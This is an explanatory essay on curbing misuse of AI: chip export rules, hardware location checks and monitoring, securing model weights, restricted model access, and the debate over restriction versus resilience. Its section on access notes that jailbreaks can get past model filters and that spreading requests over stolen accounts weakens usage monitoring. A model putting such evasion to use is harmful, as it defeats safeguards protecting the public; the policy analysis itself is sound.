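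Chinese companies can rent time on AI chips in other countries instead of smuggling them in. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American research organisation, that such remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Until recently, the US Commerce Department advised that renting out computing power was a service and fell outside its export rules.

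A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 reverses that advice. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from the embargoed countries or Macau. If the centre's operator can't or won't identify its customers, the department presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipments.

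The limit equals the full power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the precision commonly used in training, that is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of this in practice, then the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3 would take

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁷ seconds

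or about four months. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a leading model at one rented site, but high enough to allow it to train a model that was among the best two years ago.

The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had asked Congress to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed a bill, but it never became law, so a court might find that the department lacks that power.

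Even the earlier controls have had some effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a judgement that they were "mostly successful" in curbing the spread of the most advanced chips. But they have not stopped Chinese companies from training strong models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. The post does not establish whether the companies smuggled the chips or rented them. Either way, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish model weights, which a terrorist group can download.

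The rules do even less to stop a group from running a model it has downloaded. If a strong model needs about forty chips, as in the earlier example, a customer running it would use about a twentieth of the new limit, which applies only to companies from particular countries.

### What chips can and cannot reveal

An export licence covers a sale, but the chip may later move. One proposed remedy is for chips to prove where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, which only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds must come from within

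300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

of the server. A cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. With servers in several places, an inspector can narrow down the chip's location.

Location checks are one of the more practical ideas in Ansari's review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. A network of several dozen servers to send challenges to chips might cost less than $1 million over several years, and Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area that could answer them. The checks would make it harder to move a large shipment of chips from Malaysia to China unnoticed, but they would not identify a customer using a chip remotely from another country.

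A data centre's power use and network traffic also provide some information about what its chips are doing. A large training run draws heavy power for weeks or months and produces steady traffic between the chips. In one set of experiments, software that analysed such signals recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. However, the data centres were cooperating, and nobody has properly tested the method against an operator trying to disguise the work. Power use alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

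Even 95% accuracy would leave inspectors with many false alarms. Suppose that the software detects 95% of secret training runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs, and that one large job in a thousand is a secret training run. The share of flagged jobs that really are secret training runs is then

(0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 2%

Inspectors would have to investigate about fifty jobs for each real one. They could manage that with a few hundred very large data centres, but not with millions of small customers.

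More ambitious proposals would build the controls into the chip. A meter could count a chip's operations and report them, or the chip could need a periodically renewed licence and slow to 1% of normal speed without one. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose using such devices to halt all training above an agreed size. They believe credible mechanisms already exist. Ansari is more cautious because engineers designed the H100 chip's counters to find faults, not to resist an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure system would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

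By then the controls may suit the problem less well. Developers can already train models with up to ten billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections. They can also improve an existing model with much less computation than it took to train. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is to make tampering evident, as IAEA inspectors try to do with seals, because no chip can withstand every attack by a government that possesses it.

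All these methods work best for large training runs. Using a copied model takes far fewer chips. Forty chips of about 700 watts each draw 28 kilowatts before cooling, which many ordinary commercial buildings could supply. The signals also give little indication of what the model is being used for, because a meter would register the same kind of arithmetic for a question about a school chemistry lesson as for one about a nerve agent. A chip could in principle certify which model it is running, but that would require new hardware and the owner's cooperation, and the chips people already own would remain in use for years.

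### Guarding the weights

For models whose developers keep the weights private, the relevant barrier is computer security. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND in 2024, sets out five security levels. Each is named after the attackers it should probably stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Most they might spend on one attack |
|---|---|---|
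| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organisations in the third group of attackers. A developer at level 3 should therefore be able to prevent such a group from stealing its weights. Level 5 was not yet achievable when RAND published the study, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies to reach it.

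In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections that roughly match the third level of RAND's scale. In its policy, the company included criminal gangs and terrorist organisations among the attackers it meant to stop, but excluded state programmes that target it specifically. Google DeepMind used RAND's scale directly in its safety framework that year, recommending about level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. The companies set these targets themselves, and a company that meets its target may still have an undiscovered weakness, as Y-12 did.

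One of Anthropic's measures makes use of the size of the file. It limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights fill a terabyte and the system allows out one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), copying them takes

1,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB/s = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 12 days

which gives the security team time to notice. A nuclear site has no equivalent, because a guard who can carry out plutonium at all can do so in minutes.

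A terrorist group could obtain model weights it could never have stolen itself if a state's hackers stole them and then lost control of them, or if a criminal gang sold copies. RAND's categories of attackers also reflect what humans could do in 2024. The hacking ability of recent models may let a criminal gang attempt what previously took a state, so a developer could fall a security level behind even if its defenses stayed the same.

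### Choosing who may use a model

A developer that runs its model on its own computers can also choose its users. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations after finding that the model could discover severe weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Those organisations could look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

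In June 2026 Anthropic released a successor in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, was for a smaller group of customers. When Fable's filters detect a risky question about hacking or biology, the system passes it to a less capable model (The Indian Express, *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*).

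OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it announced in September 2026 as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking under its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

These filters are not perfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that thousands of hours of testing had produced no "universal jailbreak", a trick that broadly disables the safeguards, but says that someone will probably find one eventually. The company plans to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and to watch for those that succeed. It keeps customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, which some customers dislike.

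Watching over time helps because a serious project needs many requests. If monitoring notices only one harmful request in twenty, independently each time, the chance that it notices at least one of fifty is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A user who spreads the requests over several stolen accounts would do better than a user with one account, because closing one leaves the others working. Some harmful projects also need only one good answer.

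Restricting access also hinders defenders. A hospital that isn't on a developer's list can't use the developer's best model to check old software, and filters sometimes block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found while investigating the attack on its servers. After OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, its head, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

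### Whether any export rule covers weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the weights were already published (Faegre Drinker, 2025). This exemption made some sense for a rule against espionage, since a licence can't make a public file secret again, but it excluded the weights that terrorists could most easily get.

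The Trump administration never enforced the rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule, as Pillsbury notes. The chip rule of November 2026 formally removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No general American export rule for weights has replaced it. Some narrower conditions may remain, such as the limits on transferring weights that Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists among the terms for selling H200s to China.

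The government has nevertheless shown that it can order a company not to export a particular model. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to give any foreigner access to them, even inside the United States. In the letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, he threatened criminal penalties but did not explain the danger. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular leading model.

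Anthropic thought the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method had revealed only a few minor, already known weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check the claim. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

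The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone by the end of the day. It could do this because every user depended on its computers. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would have stopped its own service but had no effect on anyone who had already downloaded them.

All the controls on access fail once a model's weights are public. The developer cannot cut off someone running a private copy, or filter or record their questions, and users can remove the safety training. The developer's security no longer matters, because nobody needs to break in to get the weights. Chip controls still make it harder to run many copies of a large model, but they do little against a group that needs only one.

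### Binding rules and promises

The European Union has the broadest binding law on general-purpose models. Its AI Act has placed duties on their developers since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights.

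A limit on training computation catches some models and misses others that are at least as capable. Training GPT-4 took about twice as much computation as the EU's limit, but DeepSeek-V3, which scores higher, took a third of the limit. The European Commission can designate a model below the limit as a systemic risk, but officials have to notice it first. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. For an open-weight model, that would keep law-abiding businesses from using it but would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

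American rules bind companies that sell or operate chips much more tightly than companies that build models:

| Measure | Legal force | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| US chip export rules | Binding | Chip suppliers and data centres |
| US export rule for private weights | Never enforced, removed in November 2026 | Developers of the largest private models |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding for 18 days in June 2026 | Anthropic |
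| EU AI Act | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU |
| US executive order on testing | Voluntary for developers | Developers of advanced models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Six technology companies |

The 2026 executive order relies on developers to volunteer their models for government tests before release, according to Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside*. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, promising internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it. None of the leading Chinese developers of open-weight models signed.

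Voluntary promises have some value. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group turned its voluntary guidelines into national law, but the accord does not provide for this. A signatory that published a dangerous model would risk its reputation and the president's displeasure, but it would not face a fine.

### Restricting spread or preparing for it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for restriction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips much as they treat fissile material, by tracking each one and preventing its diversion. They also want developers to secure their model weights and build in safeguards against misuse. They point out that rival powers have cooperated before to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists,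 because a terrorist group with such weapons would threaten all of them.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think restriction will fail because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. They also argue that trying to enforce it would concentrate AI in a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the defenses an attacker still faces after using a model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email provider can check who sent it and where its links lead.

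Their approach suits cyberattacks, where defenders can repair weaknesses in software and the fixes last. For nuclear weapons, it means guarding fissile material, as governments already do. Biology is harder because, although a company that makes DNA can check its orders, developing a vaccine takes months at best, and a new disease may spread widely before anyone has identified it. Restricting a model is more useful where defences are slow or weak, even if the restriction will not last.

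Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, connects the two positions in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She accepts that a capability will spread once somebody has developed it, but notes that only a few companies can afford it at first. She calls the time before it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which governments and companies can learn what the capability does and prepare.

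By Epoch AI's and AISI's estimates, that time may be as short as four months. Its value depends on how much defenders get done. Suppose that they repair a tenth of the remaining vulnerable computers each month. After six months

0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

of the computers are still vulnerable, and after twelve months

0.9¹² ≈ 28%

Another six months of restriction may well be worth the drawbacks if it prevents half the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it only postpones the attacks if nobody uses the time to fix the weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

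Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations follows this reasoning, and Firefox did become harder to attack while access to the strongest models was still limited. But a rival may shorten the delay, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, and the organisations with the oldest software are often the last to learn that they need to act quickly.

Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that chip controls lengthen the buffer by slowing every developer that depends on American hardware. This is plausible, although nobody has measured how long the controls would have to delay the best open models to count as a success. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a society relying on delay may neglect its defences. The history of nuclear security somewhat supports that worry, because protection against insiders stagnated during decades in which no terrorist had acquired a bomb.
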